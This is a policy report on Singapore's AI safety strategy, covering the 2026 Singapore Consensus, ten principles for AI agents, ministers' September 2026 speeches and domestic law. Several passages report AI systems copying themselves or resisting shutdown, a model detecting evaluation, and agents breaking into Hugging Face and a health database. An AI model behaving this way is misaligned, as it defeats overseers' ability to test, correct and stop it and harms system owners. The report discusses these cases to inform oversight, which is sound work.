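| Policy area | Example of a research priority |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of hacking ability |
| Biological and chemical security | Studies of how much a model would help an attacker |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Filters that remove abuse material from training data |
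| Mental health and consumer protection | Ways to measure whether models reinforce harmful beliefs |
| AI agents in the economy | Ways to confine agents and identify them |
| Open-weight models | Tests of what a model can do after someone retrains it for harm |
| Loss of control and automated oversight | Tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested |

This list connects the two approaches better than the 2025 introduction did. It puts mental health and child safety, where a regulator would recognise harms to individuals, next to biological weapons and loss of control. As evidence that these harms are already common, the contributors cite an estimate by the UN children's agency that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported having their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The list extends to consumer protection, but discrimination, employment and privacy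 do not have policy areas of their own, so it does not reach cases like that of the borrower rejected by the bank.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus removed the passage about expert disagreement over loss of control. It still says that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control, and that assessing the risk is more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. However, it reports more experiments in which AI systems copied themselves or resisted shutdown under particular conditions. It treats these as early evidence about separate abilities, not as proof that a system could escape permanently. The 2026 edition appeared in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it does not discuss the incident.

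The 2026 edition also describes ways people could lose control of AI even if it never resists them. People might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, or institutions might hand over decisions gradually until nobody could easily take them back. A bank contributes slightly to the second problem if it lets its agent decide more each year and dismisses the staff who understood the work. IMDA's advice on human oversight is therefore relevant to severe risk, though only if many organisations follow it.

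Testing has also become harder. Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was being evaluated, and concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model would behave as intended. In Singapore's earlier joint test of agents, some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, a milder version of the same problem. The contributors also worry that because developers now use AI to run safety evaluations, the people in charge may no longer understand how their own oversight works.

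The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda, but its executive summary states that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods. The chapter on development refers only to "some" incidents that were "likely" preventable with established techniques such as red-teaming and monitoring. Either way, more research would not have been enough, because companies had the methods and did not use them well.

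This is the best support in either edition for the one-programme reading. If the problem is that companies neglect known methods, guidance and testing tools for companies are part of the solution, and IMDA's work on responsible AI would help put the scientists' results into practice. But the contributors also conclude that market incentives alone were insufficient, and they call for accountability mechanisms. A voluntary framework leaves those incentives mostly unchanged.

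### Ten principles for AI agents

The 2026 edition includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. It compares government guidance with the published practices of companies such as Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei to find measures that several organisations have adopted or recommended, and arranges the results under ten principles.

The companion report gives examples of government guidance for each principle. The Singapore examples come mainly from IMDA's Model Framework for agents, with others from the Cyber Security Agency's draft advice and GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. The table shows where they appear.

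| Principle | What it means | Singapore guidance given as context |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has only the access that its current task requires | IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency |
| Traceable identity | Others can verify which agent acted and on whose behalf | IMDA |
| Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what an agent did from secure records | None |
| Validated deployment | Release depends on evidence about the agent's abilities and setting | GovTech |
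| Adversarial resilience | An agent can withstand, detect and recover from attacks | None |
| Multi-agent stability | Errors do not spread or grow as agents interact | IMDA |
| Runtime assurance | An agent continues to behave as it did when the company approved it | IMDA |
| Interruptibility | People can pause, stop or reverse an agent, and it cannot prevent them | IMDA |
| Legibility | People can understand why an agent acted as it did | None |
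| Human oversight | People make the decision at set points, depending on the risk | IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency |

IMDA's guidance appears under six of the ten principles, but IMDA may still address the other four. For instance, it tells staff to attempt forbidden actions before they deploy an agent, which is a simple test of resilience. The overlap is strongest on limiting an agent's powers and supervising it, which are also the main themes of the Model Framework.

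This agreement does not independently confirm that IMDA was right, because IMDA published its framework for agents in January 2026, four months before the scientists met, and its staff then helped write the Consensus. The revised framework appeared on 20 May, the day after the meeting ended, so the meeting is very unlikely to have influenced it much. IMDA's guidance seems to have influenced the scientists' report at least as much as the reverse.

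The agreement among companies is also less meaningful than it looks, because competitors often copy one another's documents and publishing a safety policy doesn't show that a company follows it. The writers acknowledge that there is less agreement on agents than in older fields, and they call their findings exploratory.

The companion report goes further than the Model Framework in dividing up the work. IMDA mostly addresses the company that deploys an agent, while the scientists also set out what model developers, agent developers and cloud platforms should do. Under traceable identity, for example, a model developer should signal any major change so that others can check the agent again. Such a rule would have helped the bank described earlier, which replaced the model behind its agent with a more capable one, a change that IMDA's risk factors did not capture.

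Validated deployment addresses the same gap. A company should match its evidence to the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its work and the range of things it can do, and outside evaluators should check the agent in realistic conditions. The framework from GovTech, a Singapore government agency, already takes a capability-based approach that could strengthen IMDA's list. IMDA leaves the company to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, while the companion report at least describes a role for outside evaluators.

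The example of the bank's agent shows how the principles would work together. Under least privilege, the agent could access only the few websites it needed, which would make a break-in harder. If it broke in anyway, the repository's owner could use the agent's verifiable identity to find out whom to call. The bank could stop the agent with a control outside its reach and use secure records to learn what had happened. The companion report also recommends ways to undo an agent's actions, but some actions can't be undone, such as publishing a file.

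Human oversight is the hardest principle to apply, because people tire of approving requests. Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agents more often. The companion report therefore recommends giving an agent more freedom as it proves reliable, while still requiring approval for risky or irreversible actions, as IMDA also advises. This approach is sensible for office work but less reassuring for severe risks, because an agent that has handled many easy tasks well could still fail on its first dangerous one.

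The controls are explicitly limited to agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused. They do not address an agent that works as its developers built it but effectively pursues the wrong goals. Some of the controls would still help, since an agent without internet access is less dangerous whatever its goals. But the limit matters a great deal for frontier safety, because loss of control is the central worry and only the main report covers it, as a subject for research. The practical advice is again mostly about accidents and attacks.

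### Criticism and use

The 2026 Singapore Consensus acknowledges that its contributors drafted it in English and represent only some parts of the world. It notes that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and have no part in the conversation. It also warns against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify research that does not make anyone safer. For example, a company could use methods for supervising very capable systems to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor.

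Manoj Harjani's complaint that Singapore avoided the debate about superintelligence fits ministers' speeches better than the Consensus. The 2025 Consensus, by Tegmark and colleagues, defines superintelligence and discusses how people might control it. The equivalent section in the 2026 version is about "highly capable AI systems", though the glossary still defines superintelligence. The change may be only stylistic. The contributors spoke for themselves, so their willingness to discuss superintelligence does not show that the government was willing too.

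There is little sign so far that the priorities have changed what anyone funds. The 2026 edition expresses the hope that it will inform research funding, but names no funder that acted on the first list. It records progress in each research area without crediting the Consensus. The companion report cites a June 2026 announcement by Google DeepMind, the foundation Schmidt Sciences and others about investing in safety research on interacting agents. This matches one of the priorities, but the announcement came only weeks after the second meeting and before the report was published.

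Even if the Consensus influenced AI companies, this would be hard to prove. The committee built the first draft partly from the companies' own research agendas, so their later work would probably resemble the Consensus either way. Better evidence would be a company or funder that started a project it had not planned and cited the Consensus as the reason.

Such a change is easiest to look for in Singapore, because IMDA helped write the priorities and also writes the guidance. IMDA's kit for testing agents, launched three months after the 2026 edition, checks an agent's permissions, tool use and safeguards. These checks fit several of the ten principles, but they also fit the Model Framework and the institute's earlier tests, so the kit could well have looked the same without the Consensus. The evidence that IMDA uses the research agenda would be much stronger if its tests covered a problem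 that only the scientists had raised, such as agents behaving differently when they detect that they are being monitored.

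## What ministers tell business, regional and UN audiences

The Singapore Consensus leaves aside what governments should require of AI developers. Singapore's ministers dealt with that question in September 2026, when four of them spoke about AI within six days to audiences that included a business forum and the UN General Assembly. Tan Kiat How spoke to a business audience about hacking and biological research, while Josephine Teo talked about everyday uses of AI at a UN event, so the ministers do not appear to have had separate messages for business and diplomats. Singapore's position changed more over time than between audiences. It raised the idea of a UN treaty in September, and at the end of October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested beginning with a small voluntary pilot.

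### Four statements in six days

Teo spoke first, on 21 September, at a digital event in New York during the General Assembly. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *黄循财总理：AI须受人类掌控 新加坡支持加强前沿AI监管*, she said that Singapore cared about how AI could improve people's lives as well as what the technology could do. Nearly 70% of Singapore's civil servants regularly use AI tools, for example to analyse information or write drafts. The government is also exploring how to redesign its work around AI agents while officials stay accountable for important decisions. Teo said that most countries can't build frontier models and don't need to, but should get help adapting AI to their own languages and cultures. She argued that safeguards help innovation spread because people only use AI they trust.

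On the same day, Wong and 21 other leaders published a joint call for control of frontier AI. He explained his support in a Facebook post on 22 September, quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He wrote that Singapore wanted to use AI to benefit the country and its people but had to guard against risks that cross borders.

Tan addressed the FutureChina Global Forum on 24 September, organised by Business China, which promotes ties between Singapore and China. The Straits Times reports that he wanted countries to measure AI capabilities more consistently, especially where a model could assist in advanced cyberoperations or biological research, or act on its own. He thought countries should agree on the capability thresholds at which extra safeguards apply, such as restricting who can use a dangerous capability or which systems a model can reach.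 He also wanted them to share information about serious failures.

Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan listed three kinds of AI risk in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 26 September, New York time, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. People could lose control of autonomous systems, rogue actors could use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and AI could cause economic, social and political upheaval.

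| Speaker | Audience | Harms named | Remedies proposed | Weight given to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teo, 21 September | Digital event at the UN | Risks in general | Safeguards that earn trust, and help for countries that want to use AI | The main subject |
| Wong, 22 September | The public, on Facebook | Risks that cross borders | International cooperation and human oversight | The first reason he gives |
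| Tan, 24 September | Business forum | Hacking, biological research and models that act on their own | Comparable tests, capability thresholds and incident reporting | A main subject, alongside safeguards |
| Balakrishnan, 26 September | UN General Assembly | Loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and upheaval | Testing before deployment, limits on autonomous systems, and possibly a convention and a new institution | Minor, though he wants countries to keep investing |

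The purpose of each speech seems to explain its content better than the audience does. Tan raised severe risks before a business audience, which directly contradicts the two-message reading. Teo's speech to a UN audience doesn't fit that reading either, since she named no severe risk, at least in Lianhe Zaobao's short account. She was arguing that countries without frontier models should get help to use AI, and loss of control has little bearing on that.

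Ministers would also have found it difficult to keep separate messages for different audiences. Lianhe Zaobao reported Teo's speech and the joint call in the same article. The day after the speech, Teo wrote on LinkedIn that AI safety capabilities "must advance alongside" AI capabilities, according to CNA. Tan discussed dangerous capabilities with businesspeople two weeks before telling Parliament in October that firms should not be paralysed by doomsday narratives.

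Officials ranked the risks differently. Balakrishnan put loss of control first on his list. At Tan's forum, Singapore's chief AI officer, He Ruimin, said criminals with capable models were probably a worse danger today than models running out of control. Someone with this view can still support research on loss of control, because a smaller danger today may become the larger one in a few years.

The regional evidence better supports the reading that Singapore gives different audiences different messages. In February 2026 Teo advised ASEAN to begin with dangers such as abusive images and cyberattacks, seven months before her colleague raised biological weapons at the UN. Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. If it puts incidents involving frontier models on the agenda, the February advice will look like a sensible place to start. If ASEAN is still discussing only abusive images and cyberattacks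 when Singapore's year ends, Singapore will have given Southeast Asia a different message from the one it gave the UN.

### Whether safeguards slow anyone down

All four ministers connected safety with the use of AI, and three of them argued for the connection. Teo's argument was about trust. Tan gave the example of an agent that buys something for its owner. Someone must be able to establish who authorised the purchase and who is responsible if it goes wrong, and Tan said such questions were "becoming requirements for commerce". Balakrishnan compared AI to a fast car, which needs good brakes and, once it leaves the neighbourhood, traffic lights and insurance. He told the General Assembly that rules "do not stop us or slow us down", The Straits Times reports.

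IMDA's officials make the same argument from adoption, which is some evidence for a single programme. Taken literally, though, Balakrishnan's sentence is false. A company that tests a model for six weeks before release will release it six weeks later. The delay may still help adoption, because an accident could put customers off for much longer. But this depends on how likely an accident is and how well the tests work, and nobody knows either for severe risks.

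The argument also doesn't cover the hardest case, in which tests show that a model is dangerous and no available safeguard is good enough. Safety measures, like brakes, are useful only if the people using them are sometimes willing to stop. Balakrishnan said it was too late to call for a halt because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. These are good reasons to expect a general halt to fail, but they don't show that a developer should release a particular model that has failed its tests.

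### How the message changed after 2023

Singapore's representatives were already talking about advanced AI in September 2023, when Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly that the next phase would be agents able to negotiate and transact with one another and with people, according to CXOTV News' *Singapore Urges United Nations to Address AI Risks*. Digital Watch's *Singapore supports global AI norms* adds that he discussed how AI could transform global security and called for international cooperation.

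Two months later, Singapore and 27 other countries signed an agreement at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The agreement refers to AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Hirdaramani reports in *The UK’s AI Safety Summit*. Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, wrote on Facebook that countries had to work together on ethical AI, frontier AI and safeguards. The Singapore Economic Development Board (2023), whose job is to attract investors, carried the news on its website. So even in 2023 the government was open with business about its interest in frontier safety.

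Other statements stayed closer to responsible AI. In September 2025, Singapore told the UN Security Council that the question was how to harness AI for peace and security, not whether to embrace it, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). It also expressed support for ASEAN's roadmap on responsible AI. That November, Wong spoke to the leaders of the world's largest economies about jobs and livelihoods, as The Straits Times reports in *Address concerns over AI’s impact on jobs and livelihoods*.

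In May 2026 Wong gave two speeches that would suit the two-message reading. He told business and political leaders from Singapore and New Zealand that their countries could not build the largest models but could be "leaders in AI deployment", according to The Star's *New Zealand and Singapore can collaborate more on AI* (2026). Nine days later, at a law forum for young people in Singapore, he warned of wrong medical diagnoses and fatal self-driving car crashes and asked who would be liable, as VietnamPlus' *Singaporean PM calls for balance between AI safety, innovation* reports. The Model Framework already covered serious harms of this kind.

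Both speeches came before the Hugging Face break-in became public in July. After that, ministers discussed severe risks with businesspeople and in Parliament as well as at the UN. For example, Teo told the cybersecurity industry on 12 October that increasingly autonomous AI was a challenge no government or company could deal with alone, and that a lack of trust would make businesses hesitate to adopt new technology, according to The Straits Times' *Tech leaders, govt officials urged to be candid about cybersecurity issues*. A few speeches can't prove a trend, but what ministers said seems to have changed more with events than with the audience.

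### What the joint call asks for

The joint call is the most specific statement on frontier safety that Wong signed that autumn. The text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
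- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

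The launch text has 22 signatures, from the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why some newspapers counted too many countries. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), for example, gives the number as 22. Singapore was the only signatory from East or Southeast Asia. The Straits Times called it the only Asian country, but the newspaper's own list includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at first, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). By 28 October, 11 more countries, including France, had endorsed the call, bringing the total to 31 countries and the EU.

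The Straits Times also described the call as a demand for binding government oversight in place of corporate self-regulation, but the text contains neither "binding" nor "self-regulation". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call does not create an agency, specify thresholds or set up compulsory testing. This affects the two-message reading because Teo told Parliament in October that Singapore does not require developers to give the government access to their models. If Wong had called for binding oversight two weeks earlier, the two positions would be hard to reconcile. The text is compatible with Teo's answer, though the leaders put more weight on access than she did.

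Even "mandatory" is ambiguous, because the leaders address the first demand to companies. A company could meet it with an internal rule against releasing untested models, then drop the rule a year later. If the leaders meant a legal duty, some government would have to impose it, and they do not specify which one in the text.

The first demand would give independent evaluators the access they need to find out whether an unreleased model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If they found that it could, governments could use the common standards in the second demand to judge how serious the finding was, and the new institution in the third might call a meeting of states. But nothing in the text requires the developer to withhold the model. According to InfoCom, the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause and preferred to focus on managing the risks.

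Singapore's safety institute has not announced any access to unreleased models, so the country would benefit from the trusted evaluation for every region promised in the second demand. That benefit supports the hosting reading, but it also makes the signature more credible.

### The idea of a UN convention

Balakrishnan went further than the joint call by suggesting a possible treaty. He said that countries "must explore all options, including the idea of" a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Afterwards he told Singapore's press that it was too early to say whether a convention was necessary, but that "at least the discussions have begun". Singapore proposed considering a convention, so headlines saying that it proposed one slightly overstate its position.

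A framework convention is a treaty in which states first agree on general principles and set up institutions, leaving most of the detailed duties for later. The Straits Times compares the idea to the UN climate convention, which states adopted in 1992. Binding limits on rich countries' emissions came only with the Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997 and in effect from 2005. This approach makes it easier for rivals to join because it requires little of them at first. But a 13-year wait would be very long for AI, and the negotiations might never get beyond the principles.

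Balakrishnan also thought the world might need an institution with some functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and some of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out verification. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, also compared the institution proposed in the joint call to the IAEA. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he personally preferred a similar body within the UN. But InfoCom reports that he left the institution's form open so that doubts about the UN would not stop the initiative.

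Setting standards is easier than verifying that states follow them. Nuclear inspectors can count and seal physical material. Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, told the FutureChina forum that AI is harder to monitor because it isn't a physical asset that people can easily observe. A state could show inspectors one copy of a model and keep another. The inspectors would also need tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, which the scientists in Singapore listed as an unsolved problem. A convention with verification would therefore depend on some of the research in the Singapore Consensus, and that dependence is one of the stronger links between Singapore's diplomacy and its scientific meetings.

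The political obstacle is just as serious. Balakrishnan argued that rivalry and money make a halt unrealistic. They also make a treaty with strong rules harder to reach, because the leading countries would have to accept limits on their own companies. Judging by CNA's account, he understood this. He described the lack of trust between countries as a fundamental problem and proposed starting with scientific cooperation, comparable tests and fast cross-border reporting of serious incidents, which governments could support even if they disagreed about regulation.

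He wanted the UN to have the central role because it is the only top-level institution that every country belongs to. He said an agreement should give all states a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models or much money. That is fair to countries that will bear some of the risk but have no control over the technology. A small state like Singapore would also be expected to want this, since it has a vote at the UN and might have none in an arrangement between the countries that build the models.

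### Wong's incident-reporting pilot

On 28 October, 22 countries and the European Commission took part in an online meeting that Støre and Stubb held to follow up the joint call. Wong recommended "a practical and flexible approach" instead of "an elaborate new international architecture from the outset", The Straits Times reported in *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Small groups of interested countries from different regions would develop practical tools, and others could choose to adopt the results.

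The pilot was his main example, and CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* sets out the steps. Participants would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. Once they had learned more about the practical difficulties from trying this, they could consider a wider framework. Neither newspaper reports a start date, a list of participants or a body to run the pilot.

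Wong's reason for including users is convincing. He said most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses also see failures. Suppose a security filter stops the bank's software-maintenance agent from entering a repository without permission. Nobody is harmed, so the bank may have no duty to report the attempt. But if agents using the same model at 30 other companies have tried the same thing, the developer and the other users would want to know.

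A pilot could also speed up warnings. Three months passed before the public learned that an OpenAI agent had breached Australia's health database. Other governments using similar agents could have checked their systems sooner if they had known.

Voluntary reports are hard to interpret. If the number of reports doubles in a year, agents may be misbehaving twice as often, or companies may have become more willing to admit it. The companies with the worst incidents also have the most to lose by reporting them. A pilot would be more useful for loss of control, where small failures may come before large ones, than for biological weapons. A criminal who gets help from a model will not report it, and the victim may never know that AI was involved.

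Wong took the idea from aviation, where airlines and authorities study near misses as well as accidents. The comparison supports his point about learning, but it supports his case for starting with a voluntary scheme less well, because aviation had a binding treaty first. The 1944 Chicago Convention requires states to investigate serious accidents to foreign aircraft on their territory. The best-known voluntary scheme for near misses, in the United States, dates from 1976.

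Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, raised a related objection in Singapore two weeks before Wong spoke. According to The Straits Times, he said that incident reporting and information sharing could not be done "through ad hoc arrangements", and pointed to a multilateral framework that the UN secretary-general had proposed. A pilot among interested countries is close to what Gill was warning against, although he might accept one that led to something permanent.

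### Whether the pilot was a retreat

In one month, Singapore went from raising the idea of a treaty to recommending a voluntary pilot. It recommended the pilot at a meeting about a call for states to explore a new institution, but the pilot leaves out the call's most demanding elements, verification and pre-deployment testing. That looks like a retreat, and it might make cooperation easier with the United States, whose cyber director had just told a conference in Singapore that international institutions were too slow.

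But the idea for the pilot predates October. Balakrishnan had named incident reporting as a possible starting point when he raised the convention in a speech, Tan had recommended it two days earlier, and it is part of the joint call's second demand. Wong objected to building an elaborate structure "from the outset", which leaves room for one later. After the meeting, Stubb and Støre themselves spoke of building common standards gradually, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *前沿AI具风险 黄循财总理建议各国开展事故通报试点计划*.

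The forum also matters, because twenty-two countries on a video call can agree to exchange reports but can't adopt a UN convention. Balakrishnan had told the General Assembly that the world needed a "more flexible coalition of states and partners" that could move ahead while staying open to others. He was discussing multilateral reform in general and gave two large trade agreements as examples. Wong's small groups fit that description, but the pilot, unlike a trade agreement, would place no binding duties on its members.

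The pilot is best understood as a first step in a different forum, and it differs less from a convention than it seems to. States that join a framework convention accept a legal commitment before they know the details, whereas participants in the pilot would work out the details first. Either route can stall halfway, leaving a convention with only vague principles or the pilot with a reporting scheme that companies ignore whenever it is inconvenient. Wong did not say what result would justify moving to the wider framework, so there is no agreed test for whether the pilot has succeeded and should become compulsory.

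The pilot also brings Singapore's foreign policy closer to its domestic policy, where the main AI frameworks for companies are voluntary. This weakens the charge that Singapore asks others to accept duties it refuses to impose at home, but only because it is now asking for less. The hosting reading explains the choice well, since a small pilot needs an organiser more than it needs a great power, and Wong called the Singapore Consensus a useful foundation for the work. Balakrishnan had said in September that Singapore must remain "consistent, constructive, helpful, relevant". The pilot would be helpful, and would keep Singapore relevant whether or not a treaty followed.

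The Prime Minister of Canada's more demanding *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signing on 9 November, along with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering weapons misuse and loss of control, and to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Singapore was not among the six, but 15 of the 20 countries that launched the September call were also missing, so its absence alone is weak evidence of its position. The declaration remains open, and if Singapore signs, it will have accepted stronger language on standards than Wong used in October and will have to decide which standards it is prepared to enforce.

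## What Singapore requires by law and pays for

Singapore does not yet enforce standards written for developers of frontier models. Its binding rules deal with particular harms, such as deepfakes of election candidates and careless handling of personal data, and AI companies have to follow them like everyone else. Banks face firmer guidance than other firms, but that guidance isn't law. The government has announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030, but it isn't clear how much of this will fund research on severe risks.

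### The laws that already apply to AI

Singapore has no general AI law. When MPs ask how the government regulates AI, MDDI usually cites laws whose purpose is broader or narrower than regulating AI. In October 2025, MDDI (2025) answered a question about AI agents by citing the data-protection, workplace and broadcasting laws, a law on election advertising and a forthcoming online safety bill. In July 2026, MDDI (2026) added the Online Criminal Harms Act, which the police can use against AI-enabled scams. The table also includes the Cybersecurity Act, which is relevant to AI agents.

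| Law | Main duty that bears on AI | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act 2012 | Protect personal data, use it properly and report serious breaches | Organisations that handle personal data |
| Election advertising amendments of 2024 | Do not publish realistic fakes of candidates during an election | Anyone who publishes them, and platforms ordered to remove them |
| Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 | Obey orders to block content or accounts linked to crimes such as scams | Online services and their users |
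| Broadcasting Act 1994 | Obey IMDA's orders and codes on harmful content | Broadcasters and large social media services |
| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 | Answer victims' complaints about harms such as intimate image abuse | Platforms, and the people who post the material |
| Cybersecurity Act 2018 | Secure essential computer systems and report incidents | Operators of critical infrastructure |
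| Workplace Fairness Act 2025 | Do not discriminate in hiring or dismissal, with or without AI | Employers, once the Act is in force |

Such lists need checking because they can include laws that are not yet in force. MDDI counted the Workplace Fairness Act, the last entry, among the laws covering AI risks in October 2025, but nine months later it still called the Act "upcoming". A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool during those months could not have relied on the Act.

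These laws also give the rejected borrower limited protection. The data-protection law requires a bank to make a reasonable effort to use accurate data about her, and she can ask to see and correct it. But a model can treat a group unfairly even with accurate data, and the law gives her no general right to have a person review an automated decision. Alex Yeo, an MP, asked whether the ministry would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people. In its July reply, MDDI set out when it would consider regulation in general but did not commit to requiring such oversight.

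Singapore's main hacking offence applies to someone who knowingly causes a computer to gain unauthorised access, so a bank that never expected its agent to break into a software repository probably did not act knowingly. The repository's owner could sue, but would normally have to show that the bank was careless.

Withers' *Singapore Business Updates* (2026) describes a Digital Infrastructure Bill with licences for major cloud providers and data centres, which may give the government more control over companies that run AI systems for others. Many businesses use frontier models through these providers, so the licences could be a convenient way to impose AI duties later. For now, the bill aims for security, resilience and environmental sustainability, all of which a data centre could achieve while hosting a model that helped someone plan an attack.

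### How much force the MAS guidelines have

MAS's guidelines of October 2026 come closest to a binding rule on responsible AI. They apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI. But breaching MAS guidelines is not a criminal offence and brings no civil penalty, as Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains for earlier guidelines on outsourcing and technology risk.

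MAS may still count poor compliance with these guidelines against a bank when it assesses the bank's overall risk, and may require extra measures to correct the problem. The guidelines are not law, since MAS chose not to issue them as a legally binding notice, but calling them "voluntary" is misleading because a bank needs its licence and deals with MAS all the time.

The expectations depend on what the AI is for. The Straits Times reports that basic rules are enough where a mistake would do little damage. For example, a bank might let staff proofread emails with a chatbot as long as they don't enter confidential client information. AI used for credit decisions needs much closer scrutiny. According to The Business Times, the board and senior management have to oversee the risks but can use an existing committee to do so.

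MAS also gives banks a long time to meet its expectations. They have until October 2027 to set up an inventory of their AI and a way to assess its risks, and until October 2028 to meet the expectations on testing, monitoring and human control. A sensible bank would test its models sooner, but a bank could run a biased loan model for two years before falling short of the testing expectations.

The guidelines may reach frontier developers indirectly. Before a bank adopts third-party AI, MAS wants it to consider how transparent and explainable the model is and what the bank would do if it behaved unexpectedly. A developer that refuses to answer a bank's questions about these points may lose the sale. This commercial pressure is useful, but a developer could satisfy Singapore's banks without testing whether its model can help make a biological weapon.

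### What developers of frontier models have to do

Judging by the government's statements, Singapore law places no special duties on frontier developers. On 2 October 2026 Teo described the companies' existing safeguards as "important, but insufficient" in a Facebook post quoted in CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*. Four days later she told Parliament that the government asks developers for information and model access "where appropriate" but does not require access.

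The next day, Tan Kiat How said that if a frontier model harms others, "we certainly welcome that they take responsibility" and fix the problem quickly, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*. His remark does not establish that the government can require this.

The table compares what Singapore has supported internationally with its position at home.

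| Supported abroad | Position at home |
|---|---|
| Mandatory tests before a frontier model is deployed | No such duty, though the government is studying more rigorous tests for high-risk uses |
| Enough access for qualified evaluators | By agreement with the developer |
| Reports of serious AI incidents | Duties for some data breaches and cyber incidents, with further arrangements under study |
| Capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards | None for models, though sector guidance is stricter for high-impact uses |

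There is a gap in every row. It would be unfair to call all of it hypocrisy, since Singapore signed the joint call only in September 2026, too recently to have written new laws. The call was also for coordinated standards, and a country can want a common rule without wanting to be the first to adopt it. Still, Singapore could have announced that it would introduce one of these duties at home.

Wong said on 28 October that AI failures and near misses "may not trigger existing reporting requirements", The Straits Times reports. He was arguing for an international pilot on incident reporting, but Singapore has the same gap. Three weeks earlier, Teo had told Parliament that the government was considering how to use its existing channels for cyber incidents to identify incidents involving AI, and whether it needed new channels, according to CNA.

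The government's legal position has changed little. In October 2025 MDDI told Parliament that many risks from agents were "extensions of existing challenges" and that existing rules and guidance applied to them. Tan used the same phrase in October 2026. Between the two answers, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the foreign minister warned the UN about loss of control.

Policy is shifting somewhat, mostly towards duties for organisations that use AI. Teo's options for essential services include independently verifiable evidence that safeguards work, tighter limits on deployment and stronger regulatory oversight. In November, Jasmin Lau still described safeguards and standards for agents as work in progress, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). If the government adopts Teo's options, a hospital or power company may have to prove that its agent is safe, which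 will require evidence from the developer.

### Why the government prefers voluntary rules

Critics sometimes underrate the government's reasons for not requiring more, one of which is that nobody knows exactly what to require. When Cai Yinzhou, an MP, asked in February 2026 about compulsory content filters and watermarks, MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. Tests of agents in Singapore support this, because results varied with the software used to run the agents. A law that demanded a particular score might reward the developer with the most favourable setup.

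Teo made a similar point in a LinkedIn post that September. The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* reports that she expected AI to eventually need "similar set-ups" to aviation's safety rules, but wrote that the safeguards for advanced AI needed more research first.

This is a good reason to delay rules that depend on precise tests, but not simpler rules. A company doesn't need a mature science of AI evaluation to report that its agent has broken into someone else's computer, to keep a log of what the agent did, or to tell customers that it has replaced the underlying model.

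MDDI also treats voluntary guidance as a trial. In July 2026 it wrote that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. It said it would regulate if existing measures were inadequate and "a suitable response can be designed". When an MP later asked about tighter requirements for agents, MDDI referred the MP to this reply. It used the same criteria again when asked about compulsory disclosures for AI in healthcare and other sensitive areas. IMDA's guidelines on what companies should disclose about their chatbots remain a voluntary baseline.

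A trial should end at some point. In May 2026 the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the voluntary framework for agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors (MDDI, 2026). The July criteria are too general to settle her question. MAS published its first principles for AI in 2018, and eight years later its expectations are much more detailed but still lack the force of law. The second condition is a particular problem for severe risks, because a government that waits until it can design a suitable response may wait longest on the risks that are least understood.

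The election law shows that Singapore can act quickly. Parliament passed it in October 2024, before the 2025 general election, when fake videos of candidates were an obvious and imminent problem. The ban was simple to state, and the government could punish people in Singapore who broke it. Loss of control over AI is a more uncertain risk, and the company responsible may be in California.

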